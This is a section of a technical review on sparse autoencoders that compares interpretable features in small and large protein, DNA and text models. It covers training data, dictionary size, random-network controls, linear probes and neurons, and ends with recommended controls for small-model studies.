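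More training data makes latents more repeatable even after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, 5 million vectors brought loss recovered within one percentage point of the reference, averaged over the settings they tested, but many latents still had no match in the reference dictionary. The table gives the share that did match, by the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

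| Subject model | Autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L1 penalty | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | L1 penalty | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 penalty | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |

The shares rise with data in every row but show no clear trend with model size. Ghosh and colleagues used dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents but don't break down these matches by dictionary size, so its effect on them is unknown.

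In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might match even less often.

With an L1 penalty on Gemma-2-2B, absorption was significantly worse after training on 500 million vectors than on any smaller amount tested. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activation vectors to be as different from one another as possible, auto-interpretability scores were higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons, but the dictionaries generally reconstructed the model's typical activity less accurately.

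The ESM-2-8M autoencoders probably had enough training data, since 5 million proteins provide more activation vectors than the largest amount used in this study. An autoencoder trained on a small set of sequences might not have enough, even if its reconstruction score is good.

### What a count of latents means

Splitting can inflate a count of latents. Simon and Zou found 2,548 matches in one layer, but these covered only 143 concepts. The number of concepts is less sensitive to splitting, but it depends on the list of labels and can't exceed the 433 they tested.

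Retraining can also increase the number of different latents found. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight, which is about 11,500 per autoencoder and more than 100,000 in total. Some of these are probably different descriptions of the same subspace, so the total isn't a better estimate than 32,768 of how many features the layer has.

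A count can also be too low, because a small dictionary leaves out rare features and absorption can push a general latent's F1 below the cut-off for a match.

Counts are most useful for comparing two models when the dictionary size, sparsity, training data and labels are the same for both. The comparison between ESM-2-8M and its shuffled copy comes close to meeting these conditions. Comparing the HyenaDNA and ESM-2-8M counts would show very little, because the two studies differ in almost every way. To estimate how much a single model represents, a researcher could count the different concepts that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes and don't appear in a randomised control. This would give a reasonable minimum, although no count of latents can give a maximum.

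## Small and large models compared by the same method

When one model is wider than another, giving them dictionaries of the same size can mean using the same number of latents or the same expansion factor, but not both.

### Two versions of ESM-2

Simon and Zou found substantially more Swiss-Prot concepts in the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 than in ESM-2-8M. According to InterPLM's release page, *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, the larger model has 33 layers, each 1,280 wide, and six of them have autoencoders with 10,240 latents each. The autoencoders for ESM-2-8M also have 10,240 latents each, but that model's layers are only 320 wide.

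| Expansion factor | ESM-2-8M | ESM-2-650M |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,560 latents | 10,240 latents |
| 32 | 10,240 latents | 40,960 latents |

Simon and Zou's comparison runs diagonally across this table, from lower left to upper right. Both dictionaries had the same number of latents, so the larger model's lead can't come from having more chances to match a label. If the larger model represents more features, its dictionary probably left out a larger share of them, so the real gap is probably wider than the measured one. A comparison along the bottom row would tend to overstate the gap, because the larger model's dictionary would have four times as many latents.

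The larger model's lead could still come partly from the autoencoders. Features interfere less in a wider layer, so they are easier to separate in the larger model. ESM-2-8M might represent some concepts that its autoencoder failed to isolate, which linear probes could test. If a probe detects a concept equally well in both models but the autoencoder isolates it only in the larger one, the difference comes from the autoencoder.

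A better design would be to train dictionaries of several sizes and sparsities on each model, using the same proteins, and compare whole curves instead of single points. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a set for ESMC, a newer family of protein models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. For one layer about three-quarters of the way through each model, Biohub offers every combination of five dictionary sizes (8,192 to 131,072 latents) and six limits on the number of active latents (16 to 512). With these 90 autoencoders, a researcher could separate the effects of model size and dictionary size without training anything. But the smallest ESMC model is nearly 40 times as large as ESM-2-8M, so a researcher would learn little from them about models with a few million parameters.

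### ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ESM-2-8M with a version about 375 times as large. They trained TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on both models, using 20,480 latents with about 100 active per amino acid. Following Simon and Zou's method, they counted how many of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts had a latent with an F1 above 0.5. The table includes the four largest categories.

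| Concepts | Tested | 8M, Matryoshka | 8M, TopK | 3B, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 50 | 72 | 193 | 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| All categories | 476 | 72 | 95 | 233 | 233 |

The larger model had higher F1 scores on more than 400 of the concepts, by an average of 0.25. With TopK autoencoders, it matched 138 more concepts than the small model, and 123 of these were domains. Proteins that share a domain are often related, so the larger model may mainly be using its extra memory to recognise more families. Both models had difficulty with short motifs, and even the larger one matched at most 6 of 37.

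The size of the gap depends on the autoencoder. Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 concepts (33%) in ESM-2-8M with half as many latents, compared with 15% to 20% here. Their list of concepts was slightly different, and they had selected their autoencoders for the best match with the labels. If 33% is closer to what the small model represents, the larger model's 49% is about one and a half times the small model's share, rather than two and a half or three times.

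Parsan and colleagues' settings may also have suited the larger model better. ESM-2-3B is 2,560 wide, so 100 active latents are 4% of its width but 31% of the small model's. When so many latents are active in a narrow layer, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well without finding meaningful parts. But the larger model had the disadvantage of fewer latents per dimension, and it is unclear which disadvantage matters more.

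Their test of contact prediction is less ambiguous. They measured how accurately each model predicted which amino acids far apart in the sequence touch in the folded protein, first with the model's own activations and then with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The 3-billion-parameter model was consistently more accurate. In both models, predictions from the reconstructions closely matched the original predictions, so the gap in accuracy comes from the models themselves.

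ESM-2-3B also supplies the input to ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. On 17 test proteins, Parsan and colleagues removed the input from every layer except the last. The predicted backbone was about 2.9 ångströms from the experimental structure on average, compared with 3.2 when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction and 15.1 when they removed the input from all layers. Steering a latent related to how strongly amino acids repel water increased myoglobin's water-exposed surface area by 31.5%, while ESMFold still received the correct sequence. Since ESMFold is built on the larger model, there is no matching test for ESM-2-8M. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that steering a smaller model or using a supervised probe might achieve similar results.

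### How many latents a larger model needs

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active at once, $k$. For TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4, they fitted the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of variance that the autoencoder fails to explain after training has converged. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$, so it is a floor that no number of latents can get below. The formula gives these errors:

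| Active latents | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the error above the floor with 32 active latents, and about 14% with 128. The difference comes from the formula's $\ln k \ln n$ term, which makes extra latents more useful when more can be active. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor could come from structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture, including noise. The number of training tokens required grew with dictionary size, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents need four to four and a half times as many tokens.

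Gao and colleagues then compared subject models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture. With the number of active latents fixed at 32, larger models needed more total latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

We would expect this result if larger models represent more features, but it doesn't prove that they do. Each reconstruction can use at most 32 directions, which can span 10% of the dimensions in a layer of width 320 but only 2.5% at width 1,280. A wider layer would therefore be harder to reconstruct even if its activations had no sparse structure.

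The constants also can't be carried over to small models. The formula holds only when $k$ is far below the width, and Gao and colleagues fitted it to one very large text model. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, so with equal dictionaries, an autoencoder would leave out more of the larger model's activity.

### Moving an autoencoder to another model

If a small and a large model represent the same features in different coordinates, a simple change of coordinates should make one model's autoencoder work on the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on pairs of text models from the same family. They ran both models on the same text and learned two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant. For activations $x$ in the smaller model and $y$ in the larger one,

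$$x \approx P_{\downarrow}\, y + q_{\downarrow}, \qquad y \approx P_{\uparrow}\, x + q_{\uparrow}$$

Training minimised the squared error of both maps, with an extra penalty if applying one after the other failed to return the original vector.

To use the small model's autoencoder on the larger model, one can map $y$ down, apply the autoencoder and map the result back up. The maps are affine, so these three steps are equivalent to a single new autoencoder with encoder and decoder matrices

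$$E' = E P_{\downarrow}, \qquad D' = P_{\uparrow} D$$

and adjusted biases. A latent that adds the direction $v$ in the smaller model adds $P_{\uparrow}v$ in the larger one.

Chen and colleagues first tested the maps without an autoencoder. In one test, they ran the early layers of the smaller model, mapped the activations up, and fed them through the later layers of the larger model. In another, they ran the larger model but, partway through, mapped its activations down to the smaller width and back up. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better.

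| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Larger, mapped down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

Passing activations from the smaller model's early layers through an affine map into the larger model's later layers never gave a lower loss than using the smaller model alone. Either the early layers hadn't computed the information that the later layers need, or an affine map is too simple to translate it.

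The last column suggests what limits a small model. Mapping Pythia-160M's activations down and back passed them through a vector of 512 numbers, the width of Pythia-70M. This raised the loss only to 3.29, well below Pythia-70M's 3.60. So a 512-dimensional vector at that layer can hold information that Pythia-70M doesn't have, and the smaller model's main problem there seems to be computing the information, not storing it. This fits the theoretical results on superposition, in which computing new features is harder for a narrow network than storing them. The GPT-2 pair shows the same pattern, but the Gemma pair doesn't, because the larger model did worse after the mapping than the smaller model did alone.

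The transferred autoencoders were better than random but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. One reason is that a transferred dictionary can read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, no matter how many latents it has. In the Pythia pair, it therefore misses at least 256 of the larger model's 768 dimensions.

Transferred autoencoders were still useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training one on Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% variance explained with 30% to 50% less computation than an autoencoder trained from random weights. This comparison includes the computation needed to learn the maps but assumes that the researcher has already stored the activations. For small dictionaries, learning the maps took more computation than it saved. Across larger dictionary sizes, the transferred start consistently reached a given error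 with less computation. Chen and colleagues fitted straight lines to these results on logarithmic axes and left out the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula, so their lines are not reliable for much larger dictionaries.

### Which features the models share

Chen and colleagues also examined which latents transferred well. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the structure. A sentence about buying three kinds of fruit might become one about fostering three kinds of animal. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to predicting the next token in GPT-2 Small, did the same for its transferred copy in GPT-2 Medium, and correlated the two estimates.

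Structural latents mostly transferred well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while the part that handles the structure of language stays similar. This is plausible, but their test started from the smaller model's latents, so it couldn't detect features that only the larger model has. A semantic latent that failed to transfer might also correspond to several narrower features in the larger model.

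A few latents with specialised roles kept those roles when they were transferred from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Two of them write large vectors that barely favour any particular token, a pattern associated with adjusting the model's confidence, and their copies had the same properties. Another latent switches off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Its copy still did this, but it also switched on a different head.

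Chen and colleagues also trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification tasks. They then mapped Pythia-160M's activations into the smaller model's activation space and applied the probes without retraining. The probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on Pythia-160M, so the smaller model had usable directions for these concepts.

Vectors that make Gemma answer in another European language gave more mixed results when moved between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. The smaller model may represent rare languages less distinctly, which would make sense if limited capacity goes to the features that help most with prediction. But the maps were also trained on general internet text, which contains little of those languages, so the maps may be worse for them.

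Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared separately trained autoencoders instead of moving one between models. They ran two models on the same text and paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then tested whether the geometric relationships among latents in one model were similar to those among their matches in the other. For example, the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might have similar directions in one model, while the latent for "anger" has a very different one. If the three matching latents in the other model follow the same pattern, the spaces are similar in this respect, even though the directions have different coordinates.

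This similarity was high in the middle layers of several model pairs, including Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, and well above that of randomly paired latents. Groups of latents for related concepts, such as emotions, were also arranged similarly across models.

However, Lan and colleagues compared only selected latents. They removed pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs whose latents had at least one of their five most activating tokens in common. Removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. The result shows that the latents two models share are arranged similarly, but not how many of the larger model's latents have a counterpart in the smaller one. The filter also removes many of the latents that Chen and colleagues would call structural, so the two studies describe partly different sets of features.

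### Removing half of a model's weights

Pruning a network sets some of its weights to zero, which reduces the number of working parameters without changing its width or depth. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input, removed those with the lowest scores, and didn't retrain the models.

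Autoencoders trained on the original models' activations still worked on the pruned models, and were only slightly worse overall than autoencoders trained on the pruned models' own activations. They did better on some measures. For the attention output in Gemma's layer 12, the original autoencoder scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824 on how well the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions.

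Gupte and colleagues then pruned the autoencoders too. In GPT-2, removing up to 90% of an autoencoder's weights only slightly raised the reconstruction error for the MLP output and the residual stream. An autoencoder can therefore have far more weights than it needs, so its size relative to the subject model is less worrying than it first appears.

The directions an autoencoder finds can evidently remain after half the model's weights are pruned. This suggests that half as many connections are enough to represent the same features. A network with half the connections might not learn those features if trained from scratch, though, because the pruning method chose which weights to keep after training had already found a good solution. Pruning also left the width unchanged, so the features had as many dimensions as before, whereas a small model like ESM-2-8M has fewer dimensions than its larger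 counterparts.

### Number, abstractness and kind

Small and large models differ most clearly in the number of features found, particularly for protein families. But a larger protein model isn't better at everything. Adams and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who tested different sizes of ESM on a range of tasks and found that only structure prediction improved with size. Most of the other tasks relied on simple features that the models learned early in training. Reviewers of Simon and Zou's preprint pointed to evidence that ESM-2's performance on such tasks improves up to 150 million parameters and then declines.

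Some of the difference in number may also come from training. A study of protein models listed by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, found that training data and computing power affected whether biological concepts were linearly readable more than the number of parameters did. Larger models usually get more computing power, so comparing two sizes of ESM-2 doesn't isolate the effect of parameters. A small model trained for longer or on better data might close part of the gap without any change in its capacity.

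There is much less evidence that larger models have more abstract features. Most of the extra concepts in ESM-2-3B were protein domains, a category that ESM-2-8M already represents. Chen and colleagues' results on GPT-2 suggest that features in larger models have more specific meanings, and the concepts in Cammarata's image models were narrower in larger networks. A small model's features may therefore be coarser than a large model's without being less abstract. Contact prediction may be an exception, because it depends on relationships between distant parts of a protein and the larger model was clearly better at it.

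A difference in kind would mean that small models encode information in a form that large models don't use. The onion codes in the smallest recurrent networks are the only clear example so far. Affine maps between text models work, which suggests that the models in each pair encode much of their information in a similar way, but the smallest of these models has 70 million parameters. The maps would also miss any code that doesn't use directions. Learning such a map between ESM-2-8M and ESM-2-650M would extend the test to a much smaller model and take little compute, because both models use the same amino acid alphabet and can process the same proteins.

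## Controls with untrained networks and simpler methods

Latents for single tokens appear even in networks with shuffled weights, so a readable latent may reflect the input rather than anything the subject model learned. Comparing two trained models doesn't settle this, because both receive the same input. Researchers can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights to find out what training contributed, and compare the autoencoder with simpler methods to find out what it adds.

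### Latents from random text models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with four altered versions.

| Version | Weights | Vector for each token |
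|---|---|---|
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random but consistent |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | As trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | Random but consistent |
| Noise input | As trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each dictionary, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each latent. The model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The researchers scored these judgements by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

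In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, and only the noise-input version scored close to guessing. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other in variance explained than either was to the noise-input version.

The noise version shows that the high scores depend on a word having a similar vector each time it occurs. Random weights preserve this similarity, so an autoencoder can still assign the word a latent. In layer 20 of a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's label for it, nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, suggests a shared meaning, but the examples had only the string "Stark" in common.

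The gap between trained and random versions seems to depend on model size. Heap and colleagues write that the random versions scored relatively low in small models such as Pythia-70M and that the gap narrowed in larger ones such as Pythia-6.9B. They link this to the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, where auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random weights. But the trend isn't firm, since Heap and colleagues emphasise how similar the versions are in the captions to their graphs for the 70- and 160-million-parameter models.

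These scores may not be reliable on models with a few million parameters. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on MLP neurons, which mix the current token's vector with everything else in the residual stream. Heap and colleagues, and Simon and Zou for ESM-2-8M, used the residual stream, which carries that vector directly from layer to layer.

The dictionaries also grew with the models. Pythia-70M's had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while Pythia-6.9B's had 262,144, or about five per token. More room for single-token latents could explain some of the narrowing, but probably not all of it, because changing the expansion factor between 16 and 128 on Pythia-160M left the versions in the same order. But the dictionaries of small biological models resemble those of the large text models in having more latents than tokens, with thousands of latents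 for only four nucleotides or twenty amino acids.

### Why random networks give readable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and random weights preserve it. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

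The directions have changed, but the sparse list is the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to find it.

The other explanation is that random networks make their input look sparser than it was. To test this, the researchers trained autoencoders on artificial data before and after it passed through a small untrained network. Data built from sparse features initially needed far fewer active latents than random noise for the same accuracy, but the difference was much smaller after the network. They found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more. In either case, good reconstruction from a few active latents doesn't show that a DNA or protein model has learned sparse features.

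Heap and colleagues also discuss why the chess models' results differed so much, with almost no board information in the random version. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so a latent for the word looks like a latent for the concept. A useful chess concept such as a fork is not tied to any one token, and it may not be rare.

### Measures that do separate trained from random

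Since random networks mostly give latents for single tokens, one remedy is to measure how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares, here in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. Random models generally had lower entropy and did not show this rise, so their latents did not become more abstract with depth.

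High entropy, meaning that a latent is active on many different tokens, is a sign of learning only when the latent also fits its description well. The noise-input version had the highest entropy, but its latents were unreadable. In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. The trained model had some high-entropy latents that still fitted their descriptions well.

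This measure needs adapting for DNA. A HyenaDNA latent that activates only on the final G of a particular 16-letter motif has an entropy of 0, the same as a latent that activates on every G. Counting six-letter strings instead of single letters would separate the two, but it would give the simpler latent the higher entropy. If all strings were equally common, the latent for every G would be spread over the 1,024 strings that end in G and have an entropy of 10 bits, while the motif latent would still have 0. A researcher would have to compare several string lengths and look for latents that respond to varied strings at every length and still match a label.

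Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the computation between latents instead of the latents themselves. They trained one autoencoder on the input to an MLP block and another on its output. They then calculated how much each output latent $z^{\text{out}}_i$ changes when an input latent $z^{\text{in}}_j$ changes slightly:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j}$$

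This table of derivatives is called the Jacobian. With 32 latents active on each side, at most 1,024 of its entries can differ from zero. If most of those are tiny, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a person can hope to follow the computation. To encourage this, the researchers added a penalty to the two reconstruction errors, where $k$ is the number of active latents:

$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

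The Jacobian was substantially sparser in a trained Pythia-410M than in a randomised copy. With ordinary autoencoders, which lack the penalty, the difference was still present but small. Adding the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained model than in the random one. Farnik and colleagues report the same qualitative results on several models, including Pythia-70M. Auto-interpretability scores were about the same with and without the penalty, so they did not reflect this difference.

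A derivative describes only small changes, but the researchers also tested larger ones. When they lowered an input latent by 1 (its typical value was 2.5), the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the change in the output latent for 97.7% of input-output pairs.

The method is practical for small models. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder. The method should also work on ESM-2-8M, whose MLP blocks are of the simple type that Farnik and colleagues' formula covers. However, a sparse Jacobian is evidence about a whole pair of dictionaries and can't show that training produced a particular latent.

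Expert labels can provide evidence about particular latents because researchers fix the concept before checking whether a latent matches it. Auto-interpretability scoring instead fits a description to whatever the latent does, so a latent for one word can get a perfect score. This difference explains how the shuffled ESM-2-8M could have hundreds of readable amino-acid latents but no matches with Swiss-Prot concepts. *Decode-gLM* also found that its annotated features depended on training.

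Labels separate the two cases only if latents from a random network can't easily match them. In the chess study, a latent from the random model detected queens almost as well as one from the trained model. JASPAR's binding sites carry a similar risk, because a latent can calculate a site's score from any layer that linearly encodes the last 10 to 16 letters. Encoding 16 letters takes only 48 numbers, and HyenaDNA's layer has 256. A random HyenaDNA also mixes recent letters into each activation vector, and it might preserve enough of them for some latents to match binding sites. Guan and colleagues' motifs therefore need a random control even more than protein domains do.

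### Partly random dictionaries

Controls with random networks test the subject model, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder by keeping parts of it at or near random values and training the rest. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. In the last, the encoder directions were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and what the latent added to the reconstruction.

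The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B with 160 latents active at a time. Probing is the accuracy of the best single latent at classifying text, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
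| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the partly random dictionaries match fully trained ones. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the gaps in probing were narrow, which makes a good single-latent score weak evidence of a learned feature. A dictionary with 73,728 latents is likely to contain one that correlates with almost any concept.

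The baselines are also less random than they sound. With a fixed decoder, the encoder still learns when each latent should be active, so it isn't surprising that people can describe the result. A limit of 0.8 leaves room for learning as well. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a perpendicular feature direction, the latent can move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, while that between two random directions in this layer is typically only 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31. This lowered the editing score to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Much of the performance therefore doesn't require a similarity above 0.31.

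The random encoder is the strictest test of readability because it largely fixes what activates each latent before training. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, whereas fully trained latents averaged 0.90. A language model can evidently describe latents much better when the encoder is trained.

Korznikov and colleagues tested no language model smaller than Gemma-2-2B. Random dictionaries may compare better with trained ones on narrower layers. Two random directions typically overlap three times as much in HyenaDNA's 256 dimensions as in Gemma's 2,304. A random dictionary with 8,192 latents on HyenaDNA would therefore usually contain a closer match for a given feature than one with 73,728 latents on Gemma.

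Their experiment with artificial data is closer in size to the small models. It had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and the dictionaries had an expansion factor of 32, as for HyenaDNA and ESM-2-8M. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200). TopK recovered 99.9%, so the information was available and the other types had failed to separate it. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

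By the $\sqrt{k/d}$ formula, interference in these data is about 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 estimated for ten active features at width 256, so features may be easier to recover in real small models. This experiment did not include the L1-penalty design used by Guan and colleagues and by Simon and Zou, so its recovery rate under these conditions is unknown.

### Linear probes

When labels exist, researchers can skip the autoencoder and train a classifier directly on the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents add anything to this approach. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and ran them on Gemma-2-9B. One set of classifiers used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The competing classifiers, including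 logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, used the original activations.

To imitate a researcher choosing a tool, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each task, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with latent probes added. They picked a latent probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Latent probes also gave no average advantage when there were few examples, when one class was much rarer or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, latent probes often did worse than logistic regression.

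These models are about a thousand times as large as ESM-2-8M, but the argument for using a probe first is at least as good for a small model. A logistic probe on ESM-2-8M has 321 parameters, while one of Simon and Zou's autoencoders has 6.6 million. If the only claim is that the model represents kinase domains, the probe tests it with less compute and is less likely to miss a concept that the autoencoder split or absorbed.

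The autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Marks and colleagues found the gender latents behind their biased classifier by reading descriptions, without the balanced examples a probe would have needed. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods on several tasks where latents had at first seemed useful, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets.

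Probes also need a control with an untrained network, since a linear classifier can read many things from its activations. The chess probe for a possible check passed this test because it did far worse on the untrained network than on the trained one.

### The model's own neurons

The simplest alternative to a learned dictionary is the subject model's own MLP neurons. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a text model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activity count separately. Cammarata argues that many apparently mixed neurons first detected one pattern and then came to detect related ones. One began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never side by side.

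Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. A language model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so a single-word latent from a random network might do just as well. In a second, more convincing test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

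Some neurons are easier to understand when researchers examine their output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that promotes the word "John" for two subjects with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

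The case for neurons is disputed. According to a Newsroom America article (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The evidence on small models is mixed. Their neurons are less selective by inneratom-ai's measure, but the models need far fewer neurons per token, with about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model compared with 286,000 in the largest. A researcher could examine every MLP neuron in ESM-2-8M, which has only 7,680, compared with 61,440 latents in Simon and Zou's six dictionaries.

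Narrow labels may understate how well a small model's neurons match concepts. If Cammarata's finding for image models applies here, a neuron in a small network will often respond to a broad concept. Suppose a neuron is active on four related, equally common protein domains and nowhere else. For each domain, its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.4. Simon and Zou's cut-off is 0.5, so the neuron would count as matching nothing, although it detects the whole group perfectly. A fair comparison would include labels for broader groups and score positive and negative activations separately.

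### The controls a small-model study needs

A study that claims to have found learned features in a small model should include at least the following controls. None of them needs much computing power on a model with a few million parameters.

1. Train the same autoencoder on random copies of the subject model, with the same data and the same effort spent on tuning. One copy should keep the scale of the trained weights, for example by shuffling them. Heap and colleagues found that such copies resembled the trained model more closely than its starting weights did, which makes them the harder test.
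2. Score simple functions of the input against the same labels. For DNA, these should include single letters, short strings, common repeats and a linear filter for each motif.
3. Score the model's own MLP neurons and a dictionary with a random encoder. Choose the best match for each label on one part of the data and report its score on another, so that the larger dictionary doesn't benefit from having more chances.
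4. Train a linear probe for each label on both the trained and the random activations. The difference between the two probes estimates what training made easier to read, and the difference between the trained probe and the best latent shows what the autoencoder missed.
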